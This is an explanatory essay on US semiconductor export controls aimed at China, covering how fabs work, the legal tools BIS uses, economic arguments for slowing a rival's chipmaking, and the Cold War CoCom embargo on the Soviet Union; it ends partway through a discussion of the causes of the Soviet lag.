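# Semiconductor Export Controls and the Value of Slowing a Rival's Chip Factories

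## How chips are made and how their export is restricted

Semiconductor export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain chips, or the machines, parts, software and services for making them, to certain foreign buyers. The United States has directed such rules mainly at China since 2018, citing military modernisation, weapons development and surveillance. The Netherlands and Japan, where two of the largest makers of chipmaking machines have their headquarters, have adopted their own rules. A country that leads in chipmaking can lengthen its lead by advancing its own technology or by slowing a rival's chip factories (fabs). Whether slowing a rival can be worth more than further progress at home depends a good deal on how a fab works and which of its inputs export controls can restrict.

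### From wafer to chip

A fab starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across, and builds chips on it layer by layer. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), an explainer for the Dutch toolmaker ASML, describes the cycle. A deposition machine lays down a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material. Another machine coats the film with resist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. A lithography machine then shines light through a plate carrying the layer's pattern, and lenses or mirrors shrink the image onto the resist. Developing washes away part of the resist, and an etching machine cuts into the exposed film. At some layers, an implanter fires ions into the silicon to adjust how well it conducts, which creates the transistors, the switches that do the computing. Cleaning and inspection take place between these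 steps. The cycle repeats for dozens of layers, and the whole process involves thousands of steps and can take more than three months. A diamond saw then cuts the wafer into between a few dozen and several thousand chips, and packaging mounts each one on a base that connects it to the rest of a device.

Some of those chips do not work. The share that do is called the yield. If a wafer costs C to process and carries N chips, each working chip costs C / (N × yield), so halving the yield doubles the cost. If a chip has a 99.9% chance of surviving each of 1,000 independent steps, only 37% of chips will work, compared with 90% if the chance is 99.99%. Real defects cluster and vary from step to step, but the arithmetic shows why a fab with nearly all the right machines can still fail commercially, and why one slightly worse replacement machine can lower the yield so much.

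Chip manufacturing advances in process generations, or nodes, labelled from 28 nm down through 14, 7 and 5 to 3 nm and below. The labels are now marketing terms, and no critical dimension of a 14 nm chip measures 14 nanometres. Each generation fits more transistors into the same area and uses less power for the same computation. Around 16/14 nm, the transistor also changed from a flat (planar) design to a fin standing up from the silicon, which matters for the wording of the American rules.

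The smallest pattern a fab can print depends mostly on the light it uses. By the usual rule of thumb, the smallest half-pitch (half the distance between repeating lines) is k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k is at least 0.25 for a single exposure. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines pass 193 nm light through a film of water, which raises NA to 1.35 and gives a limit of about 36 nm. To print finer patterns with these machines, a fab must print a layer in several passes, a technique called multi-patterning. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so the same formula gives a limit of about 10 nm even with an NA of only 0.33.

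EUV light is hard to produce. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to Congress by a former White House and State Department official who wants tighter controls, describes the process. A laser fires 50,000 times a second at falling droplets of molten tin, turning each into plasma that gives off the light, and mirrors carry the light to the wafer. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts and fills three Boeing 747s. ASML is the only company that makes them, and it has never exported one to China.

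The rules repeatedly refer to logic, DRAM and NAND chips. Logic chips perform computations. DRAM is a computer's fast working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND is slower storage that keeps its contents without power. Manufacturers increase its capacity by stacking memory cells in layers, so people rate NAND by its number of layers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips packaged right beside a processor. AI chips need HBM because they must move very large amounts of data in and out of memory.

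### The toolmakers

According to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*, a typical fab has 1,200 multimillion-dollar tools, costs about $10 billion and takes three to five years to build. McGuire puts the tools at 70 to 80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab, and Quartz (2026) puts the building at the remaining 20 to 30%. Single machines cost from $5–10 million to nearly $400 million for an EUV lithography machine, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an overview by the AI policy think tank IAPS.

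Five companies sell most of these machines. ASML makes lithography systems and has about 83% of that market; its Japanese competitors, Canon and Nikon, sell mainly for older nodes. Applied Materials, an American firm, makes machines for most steps other than lithography. Lam Research, also American, specialises in etching, deposition and cleaning, where it competes with the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron, another of the five. KLA, the third American company, makes the instruments that measure and inspect wafers. In *Selling the Forges of the Future*, its October 2025 investigation of the five companies, the House Select Committee on the CCP estimated their combined share of the world market at 80 to 85%. Their 2024 revenue of $97.5 billion was 83% of the $117.1 billion the committee gave for worldwide equipment sales. This probably overstates their share somewhat, since their revenue seems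 to include servicing while the world total counts only equipment. Chinese customers accounted for $38 billion, or 39%, of the five companies' revenue.

The companies that make chipmaking machines also rely on very few suppliers. ASML buys its critical optics from a single German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, and told its shareholders that a long interruption there would effectively stop its business. McGuire adds that the advanced machines of ASML and Tokyo Electron contain components that only American firms make. A government can therefore restrict a fab by limiting its access to the machines, their parts, or the engineers who keep them running.

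### Controlling chips and controlling tools

A country can withhold finished chips or the means of making them, and the two work on different timescales. A ban on chips starts to hurt the buyer as soon as its stock runs short. But enforcing the ban means stopping shipments of many small, valuable items, and a customer can avoid it without importing anything by renting computing power from a data centre abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, acted against such rentals in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

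Chipmaking tools are fewer, larger and easier to trace than chips. Withholding them limits how many chips a rival can make in later years, and how good those chips are. It has little effect on output at first, because installed machines keep working as long as someone can repair them, and it does not affect the chips the rival already has. McGuire argues that the chip controls depend on the tool controls, because the United States can ration advanced chips to China only while China cannot make them itself. He is clearly right that domestic chips can replace imports, though a rival that makes only a few poor chips at high cost still needs imports.

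### The legal devices

The United States restricts exports by requiring licences. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its authority, and the Export Administration Regulations specify which transactions need a licence. BIS also announces how it will treat applications for each kind of transaction. Its policies range from a presumption of approval, through case-by-case review, to a presumption of denial, so a licence requirement can amount to a ban or to little more than paperwork.

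The oldest type of export control is the item list. BIS describes a product by its technical properties, gives it a number on the Commerce Control List, and names the destinations for which it needs a licence. In October 2022, for example, it added entry 3B090 for certain advanced chipmaking tools. American companies then needed a licence to ship these tools to any buyer in China. Some lists are international. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than forty states, has covered chipmaking tools since 1996, but it decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so it is hard to agree on new entries.

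The Entity List names organisations instead of products. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and four other departments can add a company by majority vote if they have reasonable cause to believe that it acts, or may come to act, against American security or foreign policy interests. Removing a company takes a unanimous vote. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was listed in 2020, and its American suppliers have needed licences since. The House Select Committee found that BIS then reviewed applications leniently and granted licences for tools, so a listing alone is a poor guide to what a company can still buy. A listing has also not automatically covered a company's subsidiaries. BIS issued an Affiliates Rule in September 2025 to change this, but suspended it within weeks. The latest extension of the suspension, in BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls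 for Affiliates* (2026), runs to 10 January 2027.

End-use rules restrict goods according to what the buyer will do with them. ASML's NXT:1980i, an immersion DUV machine, can equip a 28 nm line and can also help a fab reach 7 nm. According to the House Select Committee, the restriction applies when the machine is going to an advanced logic fab but not to an older one. The American version requires a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, even an ordinary pump or valve, if the seller knows that a fab in China will use it to make advanced chips. A seller of listed chipmaking goods also needs a licence if it does not know what the fab produces. These rules depend on the seller's knowledge and the buyer's honesty, and BIS can inspect a Chinese plant only with the consent of Chinese authorities.

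Limits on US persons apply to American citizens, permanent residents and firms, even when the goods are outside American jurisdiction. An American engineer needs a licence to service a Japanese etching machine at an advanced Chinese fab, but a Japanese colleague doing the same work does not. McGuire reports that when this limit took effect, US companies stopped all maintenance at such fabs, on site and remote.

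The foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to goods made abroad. It covers a foreign product if certain US technology or software went into making it, or if it came from a plant whose main equipment derives from such technology. For example, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs) needs an American licence to deliver a sufficiently powerful AI chip to a Chinese customer if it made the chip on American tools. In principle the rule also covers a Japanese toolmaker that uses US machines, software or chips, which is the example IAPS gives, but the versions BIS wrote for tools in December 2024 exempt thirty-three countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. Outside those countries, according to McGuire, the rule covers any controlled tool that contains a chip made with American equipment, and nearly every modern tool does.

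### The rule of October 2022

BIS used all five devices together in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule it released on 7 October. The half of the rule that deals with computing put high-performance chips and the computers containing them on the control list for China, restricted goods for Chinese supercomputers, and applied a stricter foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

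The other half deals with fabs. Besides the new entry for tools, BIS required a licence for any item under its jurisdiction that a seller knows will serve chip development or production at a Chinese fab making any of the following:

- logic chips with non-planar transistors, or at a production node of 16/14 nm or less;
- DRAM at a production node of 18 nm half-pitch or less;
- NAND with 128 layers or more.

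Secondary accounts differ from the rule on two of these limits. McGuire gives 144 layers for NAND, but the rule and the bureau's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, both give 128. The release words the two logic conditions as if a chip had to be both non-planar and at 16/14 nm or below. Either condition is enough, so the rule covers a fab making fin-shaped transistors at 22 nm.

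The same thresholds apply to the limits on US persons. A separate provision requires licences for goods that help Chinese companies build their own chipmaking tools. BIS set a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned fabs and case-by-case review for plants in China owned by American or allied companies. It expected about 1,700 more licence applications a year, of which 1,600 would be for chips and computers and only 50 would be for the newly listed tools.

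BIS has amended the rule repeatedly. It added Macau in a January 2023 update to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. That October, it revised the controls on computing and on tools, publishing the computing changes in a second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In January 2025, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide tiered licensing system for advanced chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

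### General rules and first moves against Chinese fabs, 2018–2026

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2018 | The United States puts the memory maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List. |
| 2019 | The Dutch government, at American urging, blocks exports of EUV machines to China. |
| 2020 | The United States puts SMIC on the Entity List. |
| October 2022 | BIS restricts advanced chips, chipmaking tools and support by US persons for advanced Chinese fabs. |
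| January 2023 | BIS extends the October 2022 controls to Macau. |
| October 2023 | BIS revises the controls on chips and on tools. |
| December 2024 | BIS adds two foreign direct product rules for tools and exempts thirty-three countries. |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule. |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. |
| September 2025 | BIS extends Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. |
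| November 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for one year. |
| 9 November 2026 | BIS extends the suspension to 10 January 2027. |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to advanced chips, requires licences for five more countries and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. |

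## The case for slowing a rival's factories

### From a fixed lead to the largest possible one

For about two decades before the October 2022 rule, American officials were willing to let China buy chipmaking tools as long as it stayed some distance behind. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a review by the auditing arm of Congress, described a practice of keeping China at least two process generations, or about three to four years, behind the state of the art. The Departments of Commerce, Defense and State denied that this was the goal of American policy, but Commerce's own comments mentioned limiting certain tool exports to two generations behind.

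The American lead shrank anyway, from seven to ten years in 1986 to two years or less in 2001. Chinese fabs went from making chips with features of 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) to 0.18 microns over that period, while American fabs went from 1 micron to 0.13. GAO traced China's progress to the European, Japanese and American chipmakers that had set up plants there, alone or in joint ventures. The United States was the only member of the Wassenaar Arrangement that worried about China's purchases of chipmaking tools, so if it refused a sale, China could buy the tools from another country. According to eWeek's *GAO Seeks Suspension of High-Tech Export Program*, GAO's 2008 update, *Export Controls*, again put China one generation behind.

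Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected the policy of keeping a fixed lead over rivals on 16 September 2022, three weeks before BIS released its rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he described the old approach as a "sliding scale" on which the United States needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He added that the restrictions on Russia earlier that year had shown that export controls could hurt an adversary and, over time, weaken it on the battlefield. Besides withholding technology to slow a rival, his strategy included investment at home, such as the $52 billion for semiconductors under the CHIPS Act.

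Keeping a rival a fixed number of generations behind has a different effect over time from holding it at a fixed technology level. Suppose that each generation doubles the number of transistors in a given area. A rival that stays two generations behind will always have a quarter of the leader's density. The thresholds in the October 2022 rule, such as 16/14 nm for logic, do not move. If they held perfectly, every new generation in the leader's fabs would widen the gap, from four times to eight and then sixteen. Progress at home and denial abroad therefore reinforce each other, and a government has to decide how to divide additional money and diplomatic effort between them.

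The administration did not take Sullivan's aim literally, which would have meant accepting any sacrifice for a larger lead. According to McGuire, it could have stopped nearly all sales of chipmaking equipment to China by banning every tool containing American technology, but it chose narrower controls that it worked out with allies.

### The ratio of computing power

Let L be the computing power (compute) available to the leader and R the compute available to the rival. If what counts is L / R, multiplying L by 1.4 has the same effect as dividing R by 1.4, which leaves the rival with 71% of what it would otherwise have had:

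1.4L / R = L / (R / 1.4) ≈ L / 0.71R

A leader that wants to raise the ratio of its compute to its rival's should add to its own or cut the rival's, whichever costs less. Each further cut of the same size raises the ratio more. Cutting a rival from 100% to 90% of its unrestricted compute raises the ratio by only 11%, while cutting it from 20% to 10% doubles the ratio, so light restrictions achieve little. But the last tenth is probably the hardest to remove, because it comes from smuggled chips, rented computers and machines already in place.

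Slowing a rival's fabs also reduces R only insofar as the rival's compute comes from those fabs. If a country imports 60% of its new AI chips, halving its domestic output removes only 20% of its new supply. Tool controls therefore reduce R most when the rival cannot buy chips abroad.

The premise that the ratio is what counts is open to doubt. A state that wants to simulate a warhead needs a certain amount of compute, and once it has enough, it loses little if another state has ten times more. Ratios matter more in competition, such as when companies race to train the best model and win customers, though the extent to which compute decides who leads in AI is a separate question.

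Slowing chipmaking everywhere, by contrast, would leave the ratio unchanged. The pseudonymous writer Gwern examined this proposal in *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay published in 2012 and later updated. Gwern's concern was the emulation of human brains on computers, which many people considered dangerous and which would need enormous amounts of compute. Gwern argued that a body such as the UN Security Council could delay brain emulation by regulating the few very large plants that make the world's advanced processors. This plan needs every chipmaking country, including the leader, to accept the restraint, whereas denial needs the cooperation of the countries that make the tools. Gwern concedes that slower economic growth leads to deaths, and argues only that the plan is feasible, leaving open whether anyone should adopt it.

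### What a generation costs and what denial costs

Gwern's essay also collects estimates of the cost of fabs. The chief executive of GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, said in 2017 that a fab for 7 nm chips would cost $10–12 billion and one for 5 nm chips $14–18 billion. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, plans a "1 nm" plant for 2028 that is expected to cost more than $32 billion. Each generation of chips usually needs several such plants, after years of research. Companies report research spending by year rather than by generation, so the full cost of a generation is hard to determine.

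Denial costs toolmakers only the profit on the sales they give up, not the full price. The five big toolmakers took in $38 billion from Chinese customers in 2024, and controls on advanced fabs put only part of that at risk. If controls stopped half of the $38 billion in sales and the toolmakers earned an operating margin of 30% on them (both figures are illustrative), they would lose $5.7 billion a year. Over five years the loss would be $28.5 billion, less than the price of TSMC's 2028 plant.

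That comparison overstates how much cheaper denial is, because chip sales largely pay for a new generation. TSMC would build its next fab even if China had none, so a government that wants a longer lead has to pay only for progress beyond what companies would make anyway. Denial gives up tool sales and produces nothing to sell in return. The cost argument for denial is therefore strongest when companies are already moving about as fast as physics and their engineers allow, because more public money at home would then speed them up little.

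### The learning curve

Denial can also raise the cost of the chips that the rival still manages to make. Chipmakers' unit costs fall as they gain experience, by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. If the first unit costs c₁, the cost after a cumulative output of Q units is

c(Q) = c₁ × Q^(−b), where the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b).

A learning rate of 20% gives b ≈ 0.32. If a rival were held to a tenth of the leader's cumulative output, its unit costs would be 10^0.32, or about 2.1, times the leader's. The multiple falls to 1.4 at a learning rate of 10% and rises to 3.0 at 28%, a rate economists often used in the 1980s.

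Most of the learning shows up as higher yield. Early in a product's life, as many as 90% of the chips may fail, but with experience the failure rate can drop below 10%, according to Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*. They studied quarterly shipments by 32 DRAM makers from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of chip. Because they had no cost data, they inferred costs from prices and market shares, using a model in which each firm chooses how much to produce given its rivals' output. The learning rate averaged 20%.

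They also found that companies learn from one another, though a firm gained about three times as much from a unit of its own output as from a unit of another firm's. It made no difference whether the other firm was in the same country. This shared learning considerably reduces the rival's cost disadvantage. If the leader has a cumulative output of 10 and the rival has 1, and each firm's learning from the other's output counts for 0.3 as much as learning from its own, the leader's effective experience is 10.3 and the rival's is 4. The rival's costs are then only about 1.4 times as high. Had the rival also reached 10, both would have had an effective experience of 13. Compared with that case, holding the rival back raises its costs by about 46% and the leader's by about 8%.

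Those estimates come from memory chips of a generation ago. For logic chips, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, used a survey of orders that chip designers placed with foundries between 2004 and 2019. They estimated a learning rate of 22% when the model let foundries learn from foreign ones, but only 4.5% when each foundry could learn solely from its own output of the same technology. The estimates differ because latecomers, including China, entered at lower prices than the pioneers. Goldberg and colleagues took this as a sign that latecomers had learned from others' experience. They acknowledge that hidden early subsidies could also explain the lower prices, although they saw the same pattern in other follower countries.

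Goldberg and colleagues estimate that a foundry learns about seven times as much from its own output as from the same amount of output abroad. With these numbers, the rival in the two-producer example has costs about 1.7 times the leader's, or 2.3 times if it learns nothing from the leader. They suggest that knowledge travels through shared customers, suppliers such as ASML, and engineers who change jobs, and they stress that companies can cut these links. Limits on US persons and on servicing may therefore hurt a fab in two ways, by lowering its output and by cutting it off from others' experience. The size of the second effect is a guess, because the survey data end in 2019, before the United States put SMIC on the Entity List.

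There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the formula. First, *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes falling costs to deliberate work on yields rather than to volume itself, so a restricted fab with many good engineers could learn faster than its output would suggest. Second, a cost disadvantage matters mainly when customers have a choice. A Chinese AI company that cannot import chips has to buy domestic ones or go without, and may well pay double.

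### Whether experience carries over

A rival that falls behind in one generation of chips will not necessarily start the next one behind. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of memory helped noticeably with the next in only two of seven cases, the moves from 4K to 16K chips and from 256K to 1M (K and M stand for thousands and millions of bits of storage). When the industry moved from 16K to 64K chips, seven firms without previous experience entered and five firms left. Since product cycles lasted only three to five years, Irwin and Klenow concluded that any gains from promoting a domestic chip industry might be short-lived.

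The same reasoning applies to holding back a foreign chipmaker. If experience with one generation of chips is of no use in the next, a rival that missed a generation can enter the next on fairly even terms, provided it can get the tools. Export controls would then need constant renewal, and they would slow the rival mainly by keeping machines from it, since the experience it lost would matter little.

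Later work suggests that experience with one chip technology does carry over to others. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, called learning between generations "pervasive" in EPROMs, another kind of memory chip. Goldberg and colleagues estimated that in logic foundries, making a wafer with one technology adds as much experience with a second technology as making 0.18 of a wafer with the second. Their estimate is more relevant because logic matters most for AI processors, but their data identified only the country of each foundry, so they had to treat every country as a single firm.

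Stronger carry-over of learning between chip generations makes missing one more damaging, but it also weakens the case for letting the rival keep making older chips. If carry-over is 0.18, a foundry learns as much from between five and six wafers of older chips as from one wafer of newer chips, and China makes older chips in very large numbers. The case for confining the rival to older chips depends on its inexperience at the frontier lasting and its experience with older chips being of little use there. Both could be true if carry-over depends on how similar two processes are. Carry-over could plausibly drop at the change from flat to fin-shaped transistors around 16/14 nm, but the estimates do not test for this.

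### Confinement to small markets

Confinement also raises the cost of each chip by spreading fixed costs over fewer chips. If a fab's building and tools cost F and it makes Q chips over its life, the average cost of a chip is F / Q plus the cost of processing it. A $16 billion fab, in the middle of the 2017 estimate for 5 nm, adds $160 to the cost of each chip if it makes 100 million chips, but $16,000 if it makes only a million. Design is another fixed cost, which a consultant whom Gwern cites put at $200–500 million for a complex 14 nm chip in 2012. Only products that sell in very large numbers can recover these costs, and another of Gwern's sources counted 20 manufacturers at 130 nm but only five at 22/20 nm.

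A firm that sells only to the military or to makers of specialised instruments rarely sells enough chips to pay for a new fab. It can run an old one for decades, because it has already paid for the machines and its customers care more about reliability than transistor density, but it falls further behind with each generation. The standard example is the Soviet industry, which depended on military orders.

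A government can cover a fab's costs when customers do not. Gwern puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $25–30 billion in 2012 dollars, about what one TSMC plant was expected to cost a few years later. A large state can afford one such fab, but paying for a new one every few years, with few sales to offset the expense, is much harder. China also has a vast home market, which the Soviet Union lacked. McGuire reports that it imported $385 billion of semiconductors in 2024, more than any other import, including oil. Its fabs will be short of customers only as long as Chinese buyers prefer foreign chips and can get them.

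Baldwin and Krugman (1986), in *Market Access and International Competition*, asked whether a closed home market had made Japan an exporter of 16K memory chips. In their model, each firm decides at the start how much capacity to build, its yield rises with experience, and it sells whatever it makes. They assumed a learning rate of 28% and adjusted the model to reproduce the market of 1978–83, with six identical American firms and three identical Japanese ones. American firms had 88% of the market at home and 72% in third countries but only 13% in Japan. Baldwin and Krugman attributed the low share in Japan to informal barriers equivalent to a 26% tariff.

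When they removed the barriers, no Japanese firm entered. Without protected sales at home, a Japanese firm would have produced less, learned less and faced higher costs. Those costs would have reduced its sales further, until entry was unprofitable. A seventh American firm entered instead, and the average price in Japan fell from $1.47 to $1.37. Protection had created an export industry, but Japanese buyers lost more than Japanese producers gained. In a simulated trade war, with both markets closed, the price in Japan rose to $2.19 and both countries were worse off.

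Baldwin and Krugman called this a preliminary attempt. To fit the data, they had to assume implausibly strong reactions between competitors, and they ignored any benefit that 16K chips might bring to later generations of chips. They also counted only the effects on consumers and producers, so their results have little bearing on a government that wants a chip industry for military reasons and accepts the expense.

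Even so, the mechanism is awkward for American policy. A ban on selling advanced chips to China closes the Chinese market to foreign suppliers, much as Japan's informal barriers did, and gives Chinese fabs the guaranteed customers that the simulation's result depended on. Japanese firms could also buy the tools they needed, which the tool ban is meant to prevent Chinese fabs from doing. Unless the tool ban stops those fabs from serving their guaranteed customers, the chip ban will help build up China's chip industry. Selling China chips while withholding tools would be more consistent with confinement, but it would give China compute now.

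### The break-even condition

Denial is worth its price if the value of the added lead exceeds lost sales, retaliation, the damage to the leader's own research and whatever lead the leader later loses because denial speeded up substitution, the rival's replacement of foreign tools with its own. Suppose that denial adds g a year to the value of the lead for n years, and that faster substitution then takes away h a year for m years. Ignoring interest, the condition is

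n × g > m × h + S + T + D,

where S is the profit on lost sales, T the cost of retaliation and D the harm to the leader's research. D should cover only technology that goes undeveloped because toolmakers have less to spend, since S already includes the money itself.

The value of denying a rival chipmaking tools depends heavily on how long the rival takes to replace them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the added lead is worth $20 billion a year for six years and the later loss is $10 billion a year for eight. The gain is $120 billion and the later loss is $80 billion, which leaves $40 billion to cover the costs of lost sales, retaliation and research. If the rival replaces the tools after four years, the gain is only $80 billion, and denial has no net benefit even if those other costs are zero. Chinese toolmakers have been gaining market share, so a six-year lead is not a safe assumption.

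The gain can also disappear immediately if another country fills the order. McGuire reports that allied companies took over sales that American firms had lost at several advanced Chinese fabs. The American firms still bore S, while the Chinese fabs got much of the equipment they wanted. McGuire concludes that the allies must match the American controls. A critic could use the same fact to argue against controls that the allies will not match.

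There is some historical evidence for a large n. Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, and they think this helps explain why China has struggled to reach the frontier despite policies much like those of its neighbours. But most of the successful countries could import the technology they lacked, so we cannot infer from their experience how long a large country would need if it could not.

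Supporters and critics often agree on the terms of the inequality but disagree about g, and data on fabs cannot settle that disagreement. People who expect the next few years of AI to decide the balance of power will accept large losses for a short gain, while those who expect decades of ordinary competition will give more weight to m and h. McGuire, who thinks that tool controls could decide which country leads in future technologies, is close to the first view.

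### Absolute and relative gains

A more basic objection is that a country should care about how well it does rather than how far ahead it is, so a policy that makes both sides poorer is a mistake even if it makes the rival poorer by more. Tool sales pay for research at home, and cheaper chips benefit buyers everywhere. In the two-producer example above, denial raised the leader's own costs by 8%.

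In the late 1980s and early 1990s, scholars of international relations argued over how much states care when a partner gains more than they do. Joseph Grieco, a realist, held that states fear this because no higher authority protects them. He wrote a state's utility as U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is its sensitivity to the gap. If trade in chipmaking tools brings the leader 10 and the rival 15, the leader still benefits when k is below 2, but above 2 it would rather give up its own gain of 10.

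Duncan Snidal replied that this logic is strongest with two states and weakens as the number of states grows. A country that refuses to trade with one rival falls behind all the others that keep trading. His reply partly applies to chips, since companies in Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan would welcome the business. It applies less if Washington regards those countries as friends and China as its only serious rival.

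Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, shifted the question from what states want to the situation they are in. In his model, states care only about their own gains, but one may attack another. When the expected losses from fighting are low enough that a state might choose war, a partner's larger gain can later become a military threat, and cooperation breaks down. When those losses are too high for war to be considered, the same states can cooperate. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post that draws on Powell, adds that any division of a fixed good is relative anyway, so the contrast between absolute and relative gains "obscures more than it reveals".

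Powell's version is the most useful for export controls because it ties concern about relative gains to what the rival could do with its share. Nuclear-armed states have strong reasons to avoid war, which is a reason to trade in most goods. The exceptions are goods that could change the outcome of a war or make one look winnable. These might include processors for training military AI, but almost certainly not washing-machine controllers.

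## Two earlier attempts: the Soviet embargo and the 1986 US-Japan chip agreement

The United States restrained the chip industries of two other countries before it restricted China's fabs. It and its allies withheld advanced technology from the Soviet Union for more than forty years. In 1986 it pressed Japan, an ally whose companies had come to dominate memory chips, to raise its export prices and buy more foreign chips. The Soviet embargo is closer to today's tool controls, but its effect is hard to isolate because Soviet industry had so many other problems. Japan's industry was healthy, so it is easier to see in Japan's case who gains when a government restrains a strong producer.

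### CoCom and its lists

Western governments coordinated the embargo through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. They adopted common controls in 1949 and dissolved the committee in 1994. Its members included Japan and nearly all the NATO countries. They agreed by consensus on lists of arms, nuclear goods and dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses), and each government then licensed exports under its own law. The dual-use list covered computers, many kinds of chip and much of the equipment for making and testing them.

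American policy emphasized equipment after 1976, when a Defense Department task force under J. Fred Bucy argued that manufacturing know-how and "keystone" machines mattered more than finished products. A few such machines let a buyer make other goods in large quantities. The best-known example comes from shipbuilding. In 1983 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan illegally sold the Soviet Union several nine-axis milling machines, with controls from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), Soviet plants used them to mass-produce quiet propellers, which made submarines and warships much harder to track.

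The members enforced the lists unevenly. A panel under Lew Allen, a former Air Force chief of staff, wrote the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* (1987). Its chapter *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* found that most CoCom countries refused to help enforce American rules on re-exports. American companies and their affiliates filed about 90% of re-export applications by value, so independent foreign firms were evidently ignoring the rules or had never heard of them. Enforcement officers also tried to cover too much, and one US customs officer abroad complained of spending most of the time "chasing after PCs".

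### Copying and smuggling

The Soviet chip industry was centred in Zelenograd, a science town near Moscow. According to Asia Times, the plan for the town came from Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, two American engineers who fled to the Soviet bloc around the time of the Rosenberg spy arrests and later won Nikita Khrushchev's support. Despite this early start, Soviet designers came to rely on copying American chips and adapting them to their own production processes.

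In September 1985, the Defense Department released an intelligence white paper on how the Soviet Union got the Western chips it copied. Robert Gates, who headed analysis at the CIA, sent the paper to outside experts (*Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, 1985). It drew on documents that a KGB officer had passed to French intelligence. They showed that a Soviet military commission listed the Western items it wanted and set aside about half a billion roubles a year, then worth some $1.4 billion, to get them. Its collectors met about a third of the requests each year. One Soviet microprocessor, the KR580IK80A, was a modified Intel 8080A, and its makers worked the American part number into its name.

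A separate programme brought in machines for production lines. According to the white paper, Soviet buyers acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. Much of it came through dealers such as Richard Mueller, a West German who at one point ran more than 75 front companies. In late 1983 he tried to ship seven VAX computers, which were useful for designing chips, but customs officers in Sweden and West Germany seized much of the shipment. The CIA concluded that Soviet planners had equipped Zelenograd from scratch with Western technology.

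The embargo therefore let many controlled goods through, though it made smuggled goods expensive. Intelligence officials told the Allen panel that Soviet buyers were paying at least twice the market price. About 70% of the Western items the Soviets obtained were under some form of export control. This share hardly changed between the late 1970s and the early 1980s, although the West had tightened its rules in between.

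### How far behind

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared when the Soviet Union and the United States first delivered equivalent civilian products. By this measure, the Soviet Union was four to six years behind in microprocessors and three to five years behind in memory chips. Soviet copies of specific American processors appeared three to seven years after the originals.

These dates understate the Soviet lag, because a first delivery may be only a handful of chips. Companies outside the Communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the analysts suspected that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that. They thought accounting for volume and quality would add at least several years to the lag. Other estimates covered broader fields. A 1983 intelligence estimate, released in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83,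 Volumes I and II*, put the technology available for future Soviet weapons about five years behind the West's, and some areas of computing as much as fifteen. The Allen panel's chapter on intelligence, *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, published by the National Academies, put the lag at five to ten years for most dual-use technology.

Officials disagreed about whether the gap was closing. The CIA white paper that described Zelenograd put the lag in microelectronics at about five years, down from ten in the mid-1970s. The CIA wrote it to argue for stronger enforcement, and so had a reason to stress Soviet gains. The 1985 computer study predicted that the Soviet Union would fall further behind for the rest of the decade, and the Allen panel saw no sign of catching up. These views could both be right if imported machines let Soviet fabs gain ground in the 1970s, until chips became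 too complex to copy quickly. Even the white paper predicted that copying would soon become difficult, because an engineer would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and then master the processing steps.

### How much of the lag came from the embargo

Nearly all the causes identified in the CIA's 1985 study were domestic. Central planners could not adjust supplies when a design changed, so factories ran short of components. Secrecy kept institutes from learning of each other's work, so they duplicated it. Managers had quotas to meet and little to gain from trying anything new. Design institutes sometimes designed products that the factories could not make.

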